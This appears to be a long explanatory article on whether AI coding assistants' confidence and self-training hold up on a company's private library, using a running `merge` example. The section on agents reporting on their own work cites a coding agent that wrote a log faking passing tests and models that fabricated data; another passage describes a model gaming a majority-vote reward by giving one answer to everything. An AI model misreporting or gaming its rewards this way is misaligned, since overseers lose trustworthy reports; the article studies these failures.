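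A company with a large internal library could test whether a model's confidence still predicts correctness on unfamiliar code. The tasks should cover functions that behave like public functions of the same name, functions with invented names, and functions such as `merge` that have a familiar name but follow a local rule. People who know the library would write the tests that decide whether each answer is correct. The researchers would record several confidence signals, with and without the documentation in the prompt, and would set any thresholds beforehand using public code. They should score each group of functions separately, since an average could hide a group in which confidence is higher for wrong answers. With 400 answers in a group, about half of them correct, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.03.

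If the private AUROCs matched the public ones, confidence would carry over, and a modest number of graded answers would be enough to correct the percentages. If they fell only for functions like `merge`, the company could list those functions and always give the assistant their documentation. If they also fell for invented names, even when the model solved the public tasks no more often than the private ones, the programmer would have no reason to trust the assistant's confidence anywhere in the library.

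## How self-training can entrench a confident error

A company with thousands of old questions about its library but no answer key could still train its assistant with TTRL, which treats the model's majority answer to each question as correct. This reward is intrinsic, meaning it comes entirely from the model's own outputs. TTRL raised scores on mathematics, where the most common answer is often right. If the most common answer is wrong, training makes the model give it more often, which strengthens the majority in the next round.

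### One question, sixteen answers

Suppose the question is how many rows the company's `merge` returns for two small tables, and the model answers it 16 times. Eight responses give the number that would be right in pandas, five give the right number for the company's `merge`, and three give three other numbers. The vote treats the most common answer as correct, so the eight pandas responses get a reward of 1 and the five right ones get 0. The other three correctly get 0, so the vote misgrades 13 of the 16 responses, an error rate of 0.81.

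A milder rule rewards each response with the share of responses that gave the same answer. The pandas answer then earns 0.5, the right answer 0.31 and each stray answer 0.06. The average distance from the true rewards is

$$\frac{8 \times 0.5 + 5 \times 0.69 + 3 \times 0.06}{16} \approx 0.48.$$

A smaller error doesn't guarantee that the model moves in the right direction. Many of these methods use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each reward with the others for the same question. It subtracts the average reward $\bar{r}$ and divides by the standard deviation $s$:

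$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}.$$

A positive result, called the advantage, makes a response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

| Reward | Advantage of the 8 pandas answers | Advantage of the 5 right answers | Advantage of the 3 stray answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | −0.67 | +1.48 | −0.67 |
| Majority | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Frequency | +0.85 | −0.28 | −1.80 |

The majority reward penalises each right response as much as it rewards each pandas response. The frequency reward mostly penalises the stray answers, but it also favours the pandas answer over the right one. The correlation with the true advantages is −0.67 for the majority reward and −0.19 for the frequency reward.

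Wrong majority labels are harmful when many responses agree on the same mistake. The misgraded responses are those that gave the majority answer and those that gave the right one. Together they make up a small share of responses in the "lucky hits" that Zuo and colleagues described, so the wrong labels do less damage there.

Weak majorities carry a different risk. *What If Consensus Lies?* points out that GRPO gives each rewarded response more influence when few responses are rewarded. If a share $f$ of the responses matches the label, each matching response has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$, which is 1 when eight of 16 match and 2.1 when three do. The paper proposes giving no positive reward unless one answer is well ahead of the rest. That would protect a model whose answers are scattered, but not one that is sure of the pandas rule, because its most common answer would be well ahead.

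### What repeated rounds do

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this process leads. They assume that training maximises the reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the current model. If the majority answer has a share $p$, the best possible result of one round is a share of

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

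In other words, the round multiplies the majority answer's weight by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales all the shares to add up to 100%. The table applies this to the `merge` question with $\beta = 1$, which makes the factor $e$, or about 2.72. The table's values are illustrative, not measured.

| Rounds of training | Pandas answer | Right answer | Other answers | Error of the majority reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
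| 0 | 50% | 31% | 19% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 73% | 17% | 10% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 88% | 7% | 4% | 0.96 |
| 3 | 95% | 3% | 2% | 0.98 |

The right answer almost disappears, although the model has received no evidence against it. Confidence, measured by agreement among samples, would rise from 50% to 95%. If the right answer had been the most common one at the start, the same process would have removed the mistakes instead.

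Real training takes only a small step towards the optimum in each round, so the shares would change at a different pace. But He and colleagues prove that if the model's first majority answer keeps its lead and gains some probability in every round, the model ends up always giving that answer.

Early on, the right answer can still win a vote by chance. If the shares in the table are the model's true probabilities, the right answer will win a fresh vote of 16 samples about 16% of the time before training, but only about 0.2% of the time after one round. Taking more samples lowers its chance of winning the first vote, to about 4% with 64 samples. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* explains that a larger vote removes sampling noise but can't correct a majority that is wrong in the model's underlying distribution, and that without outside evidence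 nobody can generally tell that the majority is wrong.

He and colleagues found that training mostly strengthened whatever preference a model already had. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, for 100 passes each, using a related intrinsic reward that favours responses to which the model assigns high probability. In 22 cases the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and its confidence grew. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

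They also found that an entrenched error can remain local. They selected 32 problems on which a fairly strong majority of the model's answers agreed on a wrong answer, and trained the model on those majority answers. After 100 steps the labels were always wrong, yet the model's scores on two mathematics competitions had risen. They argue that such a small training set changes the model only locally, while the extra confidence still helps on other problems where its most likely answer is right. This is only limited reassurance for a company, because many of its questions may depend on the same local rule.

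### Three measures of a bad reward

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies which features of an intrinsic reward cause harm. (Its lead author is not the Tan who studied self-consistent errors.) It measures how wrong the rewards are, how closely they follow the model's own opinion, and whether their errors favour wrong answers.

Reward noise is the average gap between the reward $r_i$ and the true reward $r_i^*$ over a group of $G$ responses:

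$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - r_i^*|.$$

For the `merge` question, this gives the 0.81 and 0.48 above. Tan and colleagues prove that the frequency reward has less noise than the majority reward when the majority is wrong and the right answer comes second. When the majority is right, only the frequency reward has noise. This may be why frequency rewards did worse overall. On six sets of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 25.7% before training, 27.1% after training with frequency rewards and 33.0% after training with majority rewards.

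Coupling compares the reward with $\tilde{r}_i$, the reward that the response would get from its own model's samples alone:

$$\rho_{\text{selfbias}} = 1 - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} |r_i - \tilde{r}_i|.$$

If a single model's vote decides the reward, the two numbers are identical and the coupling is 1. It can fall below 1 only if something other than that model influences the reward. Full coupling does no harm when the majority is right, so the researchers report coupling separately for right and wrong majorities.

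Skew shows which way the errors lean. Let $U$ be the total reward withheld from right answers, $O$ the total reward given to wrong ones and $p$ the share of responses that are right. Then

$$\rho_{\text{symbias}} = \frac{U}{O} - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The last term is the expected ratio if grading errors were equally common among right and wrong responses. A negative skew means over-reward (too much reward for wrong answers). The measure can mislead on a single question. For `merge` it is $5/8 - 5/11 = +0.17$, which suggests under-reward, because the vote misgrades all five right responses but only eight of the 11 wrong ones. If we add an easy question with 16 right responses and no grading errors, the combined skew is $5/8 - 21/11 = -1.28$. The measure is therefore more useful over a whole training run.

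### Why rewarding wrong answers does more harm

Tan and colleagues separated the three effects by generating 375,000 arithmetic problems with integers of up to six digits, which a model could not have memorised. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on true rewards that they had corrupted in controlled ways. More noise slowed learning and eventually made training collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers harmed performance more than withholding rewards from right ones. Strong coupling helped on questions where the majority was right and hurt where it was wrong.

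They then started from ordinary majority rewards and used the answer key to repair some of the errors. Without repairs, the model reached 57.6% accuracy. Restoring every reward withheld from a right answer raised this to 74.8%. Removing just 30% of the rewards given to wrong answers raised it to 75.4%, removing half raised it to 83.1%, and removing all raised it to 96.0%. Undeserved rewards were the more common error, so these percentages don't compare equal numbers of repairs. The experiment with constant noise avoids that problem, and it also suggests that undeserved rewards do more harm than withheld ones.

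On the `merge` question, for example, if the trainer restores only the withheld rewards, the eight pandas responses and the five right ones all get a reward of 1 and the same advantage, +0.48. Both answers become more common and the stray ones less common, but the pandas answer keeps its eight-to-five lead. If the trainer removes only the undeserved rewards, no response gets a reward and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from this question, though it can still learn from others.

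The arithmetic problems also show how much a model can lose while its average score improves. The table gives the model's average accuracy and the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Training | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 89.2% |
| Majority reward | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| Reward for the model's own certainty | 60.4% | 61.5% |
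| Pool of four models | 71.5% | 75.8% |
| True rewards | 93.2% | 95.5% |

Before training, the model could find the right answer to most problems but gave it inconsistently. After training on its majority answers, it solved each problem either almost every time or never. It could no longer solve about 29% of the problems even once in 16 attempts. When the rewards were based on the correct answers instead, the model learned to reliably solve nearly all the problems it had previously solved only occasionally, so the loss came from the majority-answer labels and not from reinforcement learning itself.

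### Pooling several models

Tan and colleagues propose a remedy called RLER (reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards), which reduces the coupling by having several models vote together. In the main version, two copies of the same model each answer every question eight times, and their combined vote decides the label. If the vote is close, the reward for each answer is mostly its frequency. If one answer dominates, the reward is closer to all or nothing. The method also trains on fewer majority responses when agreement is weak. Each copy trains on a different part of the data, which makes their answers diverge, and the researchers merge the copies into a single model at the end.

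On the six sets of competition problems, the merged model averaged 37.5%, compared with 35.3% for the best other intrinsic method and 38.9% for training with verifiable rewards. The paper describes these differences as 6.2% better and 3.6% worse in relative terms, which correspond to 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points. Training the model on its own verdicts as a judge was the worst option, lowering its score from 25.7% to 13.4%.

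The gap was much wider on the arithmetic problems, where pooling even four models left accuracy almost 22 points below training with true rewards. The gap was smaller for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which reached 63.9% against 70.2% with true rewards. Private questions, like the arithmetic problems, don't appear in the training data, so the gap on them may be larger than the small one on competition mathematics.

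Pooling votes can help only if the models make different mistakes. At the start of training, the two copies' joint vote was right 0.5 percentage points more often than their separate votes. The advantage grew to about five points and then shrank to two. Two copies of a model that learned the pandas rule would most likely agree on it, so their combined vote would not reveal the mistake.

### Running code as a check

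Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call a wrong answer that wins the majority vote "false-popular". They found that such answers become sharply more common as problems get harder.

The T³RL method adds outside evidence to the vote. A second language model reads the question and one of the responses, then writes a short Python program to recalculate the answer. It is instructed not to assume that the response is correct. If the program's output matches the response, that response counts as five votes instead of one.

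On the `merge` question, the right answer starts with five votes and the pandas answer with eight. Each response that passes the check adds four votes to its answer, so the right answer wins if more right responses than pandas responses pass. For example, if three right responses and two pandas responses pass, the right answer wins 17 to 16. The check doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as it favours the right answer.

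The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

| Test | Untrained | Majority vote | Vote with code checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| AMC | 28.6% | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| MATH-500 | 32.7% | 73.0% | 74.6% |

The checks improved the result in all 15 combinations of model and test. On MATH-500, the gain grew from 0.2 points on the easiest level to 2 points on the hardest. The exact size of the five-point gain on AIME is uncertain, because it amounts to only about one and a half problems and results varied by about two points between runs.

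Some of the benefit came from having a checker at all. On AIME, the 1.5-billion-parameter checker raised accuracy from 15.8% to 18.3% without running code, and to 20.8% when it ran code. When the model being trained wrote its own checking programs, it reached 16.7%. Two other models gained nearly as much from checking themselves as from using the separate checker.

The checks were often wrong, with an accuracy of about 73%, and discarding every response that failed worked less well than giving extra votes to those that passed. A checker with only 0.5 billion parameters made training worse than a plain majority vote. It sometimes wrote a program that printed the proposed answer without calculating anything. Letting the model run code while answering also made results worse. Liao and colleagues think that this mixed coding mistakes with reasoning mistakes, and that the majority vote then amplified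 both.

A more reliable check made a much larger difference. In one set of logic puzzles, the solver must work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. Majority-vote training lowered a small model's accuracy on these puzzles from 52.1% to 48.6%, but accuracy rose to 78.5% when a logic program checked the solutions.

For `merge`, whether the checking program catches the error depends on which function it calls. If it imports pandas, it will confirm the wrong answer with what looks like hard evidence. If it runs the company's own function on the two tables, it will return the right number of rows. There may be no program that can check an answer about a contract or an internal procedure, in which case someone would have to look up the rule.

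### Why bespoke domains invite false majorities

Tan and colleagues say intrinsic rewards are especially valuable for private corpora and industrial applications, because these have plenty of unlabelled data but few labels. A company may have years of support tickets and code reviews, but few people with time to write answer keys. Training on majority answers would use all of that material without the expense of writing them.

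The model is likely to give the same wrong answer repeatedly to many of the same company's questions. Suppose the company collects 1,000 questions. It follows the public rule on 600 of them and its own rule on the other 400. The model can't tell the two groups apart and gives the public answer 80% of the time in both. In the second group, it gives the company's answer 10% of the time. The table shows what happens if training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question.

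| Questions | Agreement before | Accuracy before | Agreement after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 that follow the public rule | 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 400 with a local rule | 80% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| All 1,000 | 80% | 52% | 100% | 60% |

Average accuracy rises by eight points, so a test on a random sample of questions would make the training look successful. But before training, 16 attempts at a question with a local rule had an 81% chance of producing the right answer at least once, and after training they have no chance. The training has removed the correct answers that a test or a knowledgeable colleague could have picked out. Measuring agreement would not reveal this loss either, since agreement is the same for both groups throughout.

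Labelling some of the questions can help, but the choice of questions matters. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) confirmed that wrong labels were the main cause of the damage, because performance stopped deteriorating when they left questions with wrong majority answers out of the training. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 36.5% on six mathematics tests after training on majority answers alone, and 44.6% after training with a true label for every question. With true labels for a random 20% of the questions and majority answers for the rest, it averaged 35.5%, no better than with no labels. Their own method, CARE, reached 43.6% with true labels for the same share of questions.

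CARE trains small classifiers to predict which majority answers are wrong and how much a true label would change the training. It obtains true labels for the questions where the change would be largest, keeps the majority answers that look most reliable and discards the rest. Wang and colleagues measure this change as the distance between the advantages under the true label and under the majority label. For the 16 responses about `merge`, the distance is 7.3. If no response had been right, it would be 4, because the true label would stop the model from learning the pandas answer but there would be no right response to reinforce.

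An expert at the company should therefore start with questions on which the assistant usually gives the public answer but sometimes the local one. The classifiers rely partly on how the votes are spread, so they might not find these questions. In the example above, the model's answers to a question agree with each other equally often in both groups. The expert could instead begin with the functions that share a name with a public one.

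## How far self-improvement goes without outside evidence

If nobody at the company has time to label anything, the assistant can still learn from its own verdicts. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured how much less effective this is than the same training on true labels. They used logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, like those Liao and colleagues used. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

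The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged every solution 16 times. A solution counted as good if at least 60% of the verdicts were favourable and as bad if at least 60% were unfavourable. The researchers dropped the unclear cases, paired good solutions with bad ones and trained the model on the pairs with DPO (direct preference optimization). For a preferred solution $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the training loss is

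$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities, $\pi$ gives those of the model in training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the preferred solution becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. In the comparison runs, an answer key decided which solutions were good.

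The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Google, on new puzzles with two to eight people.

| Training | Model's own verdicts | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| One round, 2–3 people | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| One round, with written criticism and revision | 42.2% | – |
| Three rounds, 2–3 people | 44.1% | – |
| One round with 2–3 people, then one with 4–5 | 44.8% | 53.3% |

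Training with the model's own verdicts improved accuracy, but training with the answer key led to accuracy that was 6 points higher after one round and 8.5 points higher after two. On the hardest puzzles, with six to eight people, the two-stage training raised accuracy from 10.3% to 20.6% with the model's verdicts and to 28.2% with the key.

Repeating the process on the same puzzles soon stopped helping, and the third round added less than one point. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, the model solved 78.0% of them at least once before training and 78.8% after three rounds. Training mostly made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve, as the theory of sharpening predicts, and taught it to solve hardly any new ones.

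The gains were smaller when Qi and colleagues trained the same model on a broad collection of reasoning questions, including proofs and open-ended science questions. Its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and from 84.5% to 87.4% on word problems with tables, but stayed level on school mathematics. The researchers suspect the model couldn't reliably tell a sound open-ended argument from a plausible but flawed one.

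### How good a model must be before its own feedback helps

The smallest model gained almost nothing from its own verdicts, while the largest gained nearly as much from its own verdicts as from training with the key. The table's last column shows the best gain from the model's own verdicts divided by the gain from one round with the key.

| Model | Before | Best with own verdicts | With answer key | Share of the gain |
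|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 42.2% | 46.6% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 53.6% | 87% |

The number of misleading training pairs helps to explain the difference. Suppose a check accepts right solutions at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$. A pair is helpful if the accepted solution is right and the rejected one is wrong, and harmful if the accepted one is wrong and the rejected one is right. Among pairs from the same puzzle,

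$$\frac{\text{helpful pairs}}{\text{harmful pairs}} = \frac{a(1-b)}{b(1-a)},$$

whatever share of the solutions is right. In a test on 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones, which gives three helpful pairs for every two harmful ones. The 1-billion-parameter model accepted 16 and 15, or about eleven helpful pairs for every ten harmful ones, so its training signal was almost pure noise. These rates are rough because the samples were small.

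Training also made the larger model better at checking solutions. After one round, it accepted 31 of the right solutions and only 9 of the wrong ones. The second round still added only 2.6 points, so better checking doesn't guarantee a bigger gain.

The 12-billion-parameter model got its best result by criticising its solutions in writing and revising them for up to four rounds. Each training pair consisted of a version it had rejected and the revision it then accepted. Revising solutions also requires some skill. When the 4-billion-parameter model made one revision in each of 100 cases, it corrected 27 wrong solutions and spoiled 12 right ones. The smallest model corrected and spoiled nearly equal numbers of solutions.

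Qi and colleagues suggest, based on only a few models, that a model needs roughly 30% accuracy on these puzzles before its verdicts do more good than harm. The Qwen model is larger than Gemma 3 4B but captured much less of the possible gain, so skill at the task seems to matter more than size. An assistant can be excellent at pandas and still be no better than the 1-billion-parameter model at judging code that uses the company's `merge`.

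Even the runs without labels depended on some outside evidence, because the table shows the best of several settings, and identifying the best required an answer key. At other thresholds for accepting a solution, the smallest model ended up between 5.6% and 6.5%, below where it started. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma's accuracy at checking puzzle solutions also depended on the prompt's wording. It ranged from 68% to 90% across four prompts, and was lowest with the prompt written specially for these puzzles.

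### Gains that turn into losses

A model can lose its gains if training continues for longer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for matching its own majority answers, much as TTRL does, but on large collections of mathematics problems. Its accuracy on three other sets of competition problems at first rose about as fast as it did with true labels, and peaked at roughly double the starting level. When the model trained on the hardest collection, which has 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

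When responses are rewarded for matching the majority answer, a model can earn the highest possible reward by ending every response to every question in "1". In training, the reward rose sharply just as accuracy collapsed. Accuracy kept improving when the model was trained on the same problems with true labels, so the majority-answer reward probably caused the collapse.

Two changes prevented the collapse without using labels. One was to fix the majority answers from the original model before training. The other was to train only on the third of the problems where the model's answers agreed most, which brought accuracy close to that of training with true labels on the full collection. The second change could backfire at the company, because the questions with the most agreement may include those where the assistant always applies the pandas rule.

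Even a reliable outside check doesn't always prevent a decline. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen models on competitive programming problems, with rewards from an automatic grader. In one long run, the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% within 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The problems and the grader stayed the same throughout. Lin thinks continued training made the model's programs too uniform and overwrote more general programming skills.

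Shorter runs showed the same pattern. Lin trained several copies of the model in ten successive campaigns of 20 steps, and within a campaign the success rate typically ended about 17 points below its peak. Lin raised the final success rate from 11.8% to 22.2% by carrying forward the best version from each campaign and stopping the next one three steps after the previous peak. Some declines in self-training may therefore come from the training algorithm, even when the rewards are correct.

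Calibration can also get worse when a model revises its answers without any training. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), two small Llama models answered multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, then criticised and revised their answers over several rounds. Expected calibration error (ECE) tended to rise from round to round, and by the fifth round high-confidence answers were less accurate than at the start. The calibration errors were so large that the models must have been getting most questions wrong, so the direction of the trend is better evidence than its size.

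Rescaling the confidence scores once, after all the revisions, reduced the ECE the most. The benefit of rescaling only at the start didn't last, because later revisions changed the scores again. The paper's abstract recommends rescaling after every round, but its results and conclusion favour doing it once at the end. If an assistant reviews its code several times, its confidence should therefore be calibrated on the final version.

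### Model collapse and the value of real data

Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on their own outputs degenerate, losing rare patterns first. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that this happens when generated samples replace the earlier data.

Suppose one text in 1,000 follows the company's rule for `merge`. A model learns this proportion exactly and writes 1,000 new texts, which become the only training data for the next model. The chance that none of them follows the company's rule is

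$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

Once a rare rule disappears from the generated texts, no later model can learn it from them. If each model reproduces the rule in the same proportion of texts as it saw, the chance that the rule has disappeared grows to about 53% after two batches and 73% after five. A pattern found in half of the texts would have almost no chance of disappearing.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse can be avoided if developers keep the real data and add generated data to it. In the example, every training set would include the original text about `merge`, so the rule could become rarer but not vanish. The company should therefore include its real documentation and code whenever it trains on the assistant's output.

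This kind of collapse differs from the decline that Shafayat and colleagues saw, where the reward favoured a single answer to every question. Keeping real text in the training data wouldn't change that reward. According to Chen and colleagues' survey of self-improvement, the evidence so far suggests that systems learning only from themselves degrade, but that no practical system has to learn that way.

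### Agents that report on their own work

An agent that works for hours may rely on its own records of earlier steps. The Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own program and keeps an archive of versions tested on programming benchmarks. Its developers reported that one version wrote a log that appeared to show passing tests, although it hadn't run any. The log stayed in the agent's context, and the agent later took it as evidence that its changes worked.

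Agents can also misreport what their own data show. Chen and colleagues cite a position paper on simulated physics experiments in which agents reached the correct answer but defended the wrong explanation and made general claims that their own data contradicted. The position paper argues that evaluators should score the answer, the explanation and the honesty of the report separately.

Chen and colleagues describe SciIntegrity-Bench, a test that put seven models in situations where the only honest response was to admit failure. The models failed the test 34.2% of the time. When the data they needed were missing, all seven made up data, though some disclosed it. Removing the pressure to finish the task greatly reduced undisclosed fabrication, but the models still made up data.

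Reviewers who read only the report may miss such problems. In another study in the survey, automated reviewers rated the best agent's research papers as highly as the average human submission to a major machine learning conference. Reviewers who also examined the code and results found that these ratings overstated the papers' quality. Pu and colleagues cite evidence that a model's reviews of code can also become more favourable while the code gets worse.

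Repeated self-criticism can also stop producing new information. The Mirror Loop study, which Chen and colleagues summarise, had models from three companies criticise and revise their work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but a single verification step in the third round raised it again. A drop in new information could mean that an answer is finished, so this measure alone doesn't show that the answers had stopped improving.

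The survey describes one agent, A-Evolve-Training, that did detect that its own measure of progress had become misleading. It ran the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human help. Its internal score reached record highs while its score on an outside test stayed flat, and without that test it would have had no evidence that the internal score was wrong. It began to treat further rises in the internal score as a reason to reject a change. Its final score on a public leaderboard was 0.86, against 0.87 for the best human entry.

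### Ranking the feedback signals

The ranking by Chen and colleagues has four levels, with proof checkers at the top and a model's own judgement at the bottom. The examples in the last column apply the ranking to the private library.

| Signal | Main weakness | Example with `merge` |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier, such as a proof checker | Covers few tasks | Proves that the code meets a written specification |
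| Execution, such as tests and compilers | Passing the tests doesn't prove the code correct | Runs the company's function on two sample tables |
| Learned judge, such as another language model | Limited by its own competence, and open to manipulation | Reviews the code, perhaps assuming the pandas rule |
| The model's own confidence or agreement | Cheapest and easiest to manipulate | Counts how many samples give the same answer |

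They describe the link between stronger signals and larger improvements as a pattern in the literature rather than a measured law. The experiments above include exceptions in both directions. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma did nearly as well training on its own verdicts as with an answer key, and Lin's models collapsed even though a program graded their code. The ranking is more useful for judging how far to trust a signal than for predicting the result of a particular training run.

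Execution can also catch fewer mistakes than its place in the ranking suggests. Pu and colleagues describe a study of changes to a small coding agent, in which the project's existing tests rejected only 25.3% of the changes that altered its behaviour. Test suites chosen by a search method rejected 59.9%, and wrongly rejected 4% of harmless changes. If a company's tests covered `merge` poorly, they would miss many of the assistant's mistakes.

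Even a proof shows only that code satisfies its specification. If the specification for `merge` describes the pandas rule by mistake, a proof checker will correctly confirm that the wrong code satisfies it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking takes the goal as given. In a bespoke domain, finding out the correct rule may be harder than checking code against it.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

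As with STaR, training on every solution with the right answer can teach a model the faulty reasoning behind lucky guesses. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, tested a stricter filter on school mathematics problems. A filter that checks only the answer would keep a solution that contains the error 9 × 5 = 50 but ends with the correct answer, 45.

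Zhang's filter also recalculates the arithmetic in each solution and rejects the solution if more than 20% of the calculations it can parse are wrong. It then checks for quantities that change without explanation and for impossible values, such as a negative number of people. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which started at 80.5%, went through five rounds of training on its own solutions under four different filters.

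| Solutions kept for training | Share kept in round 1 | Accuracy after round 1 | After round 3 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random for each problem | 12.5% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Those matching the majority answer | 80% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
| Those with the right answer | 78% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Those with the right answer and sound steps | 52% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

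The strict filter discarded about a third of the solutions with right answers and was the only filter that raised accuracy in every round. It also raised accuracy on the harder MATH-500 problems from 45.5% to 51.2%, while training on every solution with a right answer reached 46.2%. Majority voting used no labels, but its accuracy on the school problems was within a point of that achieved with the answer key, probably because the majority answer is usually right when a model is right 80% of the time.

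These results come from one small model, and Zhang doesn't report how much they would vary if the training were repeated. The strict filter also used the answer key, so the study doesn't show how well checking the steps works by itself. But recalculating arithmetic needs no key, and a company could do it for any task that involves numbers.

Checking the steps catches slips but not false assumptions. If the assistant wrongly assumes that the pandas rule for `merge` applies and then follows it perfectly, every step will pass the check but the answer will still be wrong.

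### How little outside evidence is enough

Chen and colleagues cite a theoretical result that self-training degenerates if the share of outside information shrinks towards zero. Nobody has yet established the smallest share that would prevent this. The experiments suggest that the amount needed depends on what the evidence is used for.

Deciding when to stop training requires only a small set of problems with known answers. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of their hardest collection, about 174 problems, and tracked the model's accuracy on them as it trained. Stopping when that accuracy peaked kept accuracy on all the other test sets close to its best, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on each set.

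Teaching the model takes more labels, and when they are used makes a large difference. In the puzzle experiments, Gemma 3 4B reached 53.2% when it trained first on its own verdicts and then with the answer key. It reached at most 48.0% when it trained first with the key, on puzzles with two or three people, and then on its own verdicts, on puzzles with four or five. When the two-stage training used the model's verdicts for the easy puzzles and the key for the harder ones, the model reached 53.3%, the same as with the key throughout. Its own verdicts therefore fully replaced the labels on the easier puzzles, but the harder ones still needed labels.

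Written instructions can also serve as outside evidence. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark on which procedures written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain. One page of instructions from a programmer who knows the company's `merge` might therefore help a model more than many rounds of self-criticism.

A small random sample of labeled questions could still fail to show the company that training had made the assistant worse on its local rules. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, training on majority answers raised average accuracy but reduced accuracy on the 400 questions with a local rule from 10% to zero. A 1% sample would contain ten questions, only about four of them with a local rule, and the assistant would probably get all four wrong both before and after training. To notice the drop, the company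 would need a separate test of questions with a local rule. On 50 such questions, it could expect about five right answers before training and none after.

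## Detecting wrong self-judgements without an answer key

A test of 50 questions about local rules would show the company how often its assistant gets such questions wrong, but not which of the next thousand answers are wrong, and nobody has time to check them all. A detector gives each new answer a score, so people can check the most suspicious answers first. Researchers have built detectors that work without the correct answer to the question being checked, though some require graded answers to other questions in advance.

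### Answers that vary from sample to sample

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answer varies when the model answers the same question repeatedly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, aimed to catch confabulations, their name for errors that are arbitrary as well as wrong. When they asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, for example, a model sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. The procedure is:

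1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. A language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer.
3. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c.$$

If ten answers split by meaning into groups of 5, 3 and 2, the entropy is $0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be 2.30 if all ten answers had different meanings, and 0 if they were identical, whether they were right or wrong.

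Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy computed over exact wordings, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal activity. The classifier did worse when trained on questions from a different set. The models were from 2023, so the ranking of methods matters more than the exact scores.

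Long answers take more work to check. The researchers split 21 short biographies by GPT-4 into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim might answer. They then had GPT-4 answer every question three more times. The method can also group answers incorrectly. When one model answered a question sometimes with "1998" and sometimes with "1 October 1998", the method counted these as different answers. For code, it may be safer to run the samples on the same data and group them by result.

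Semantic entropy should work well if the assistant invents a different function name each time. It can't detect the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied. For example, if the assistant always applies the pandas rule to `merge`, the entropy is zero.

### Reading the model's internal activity

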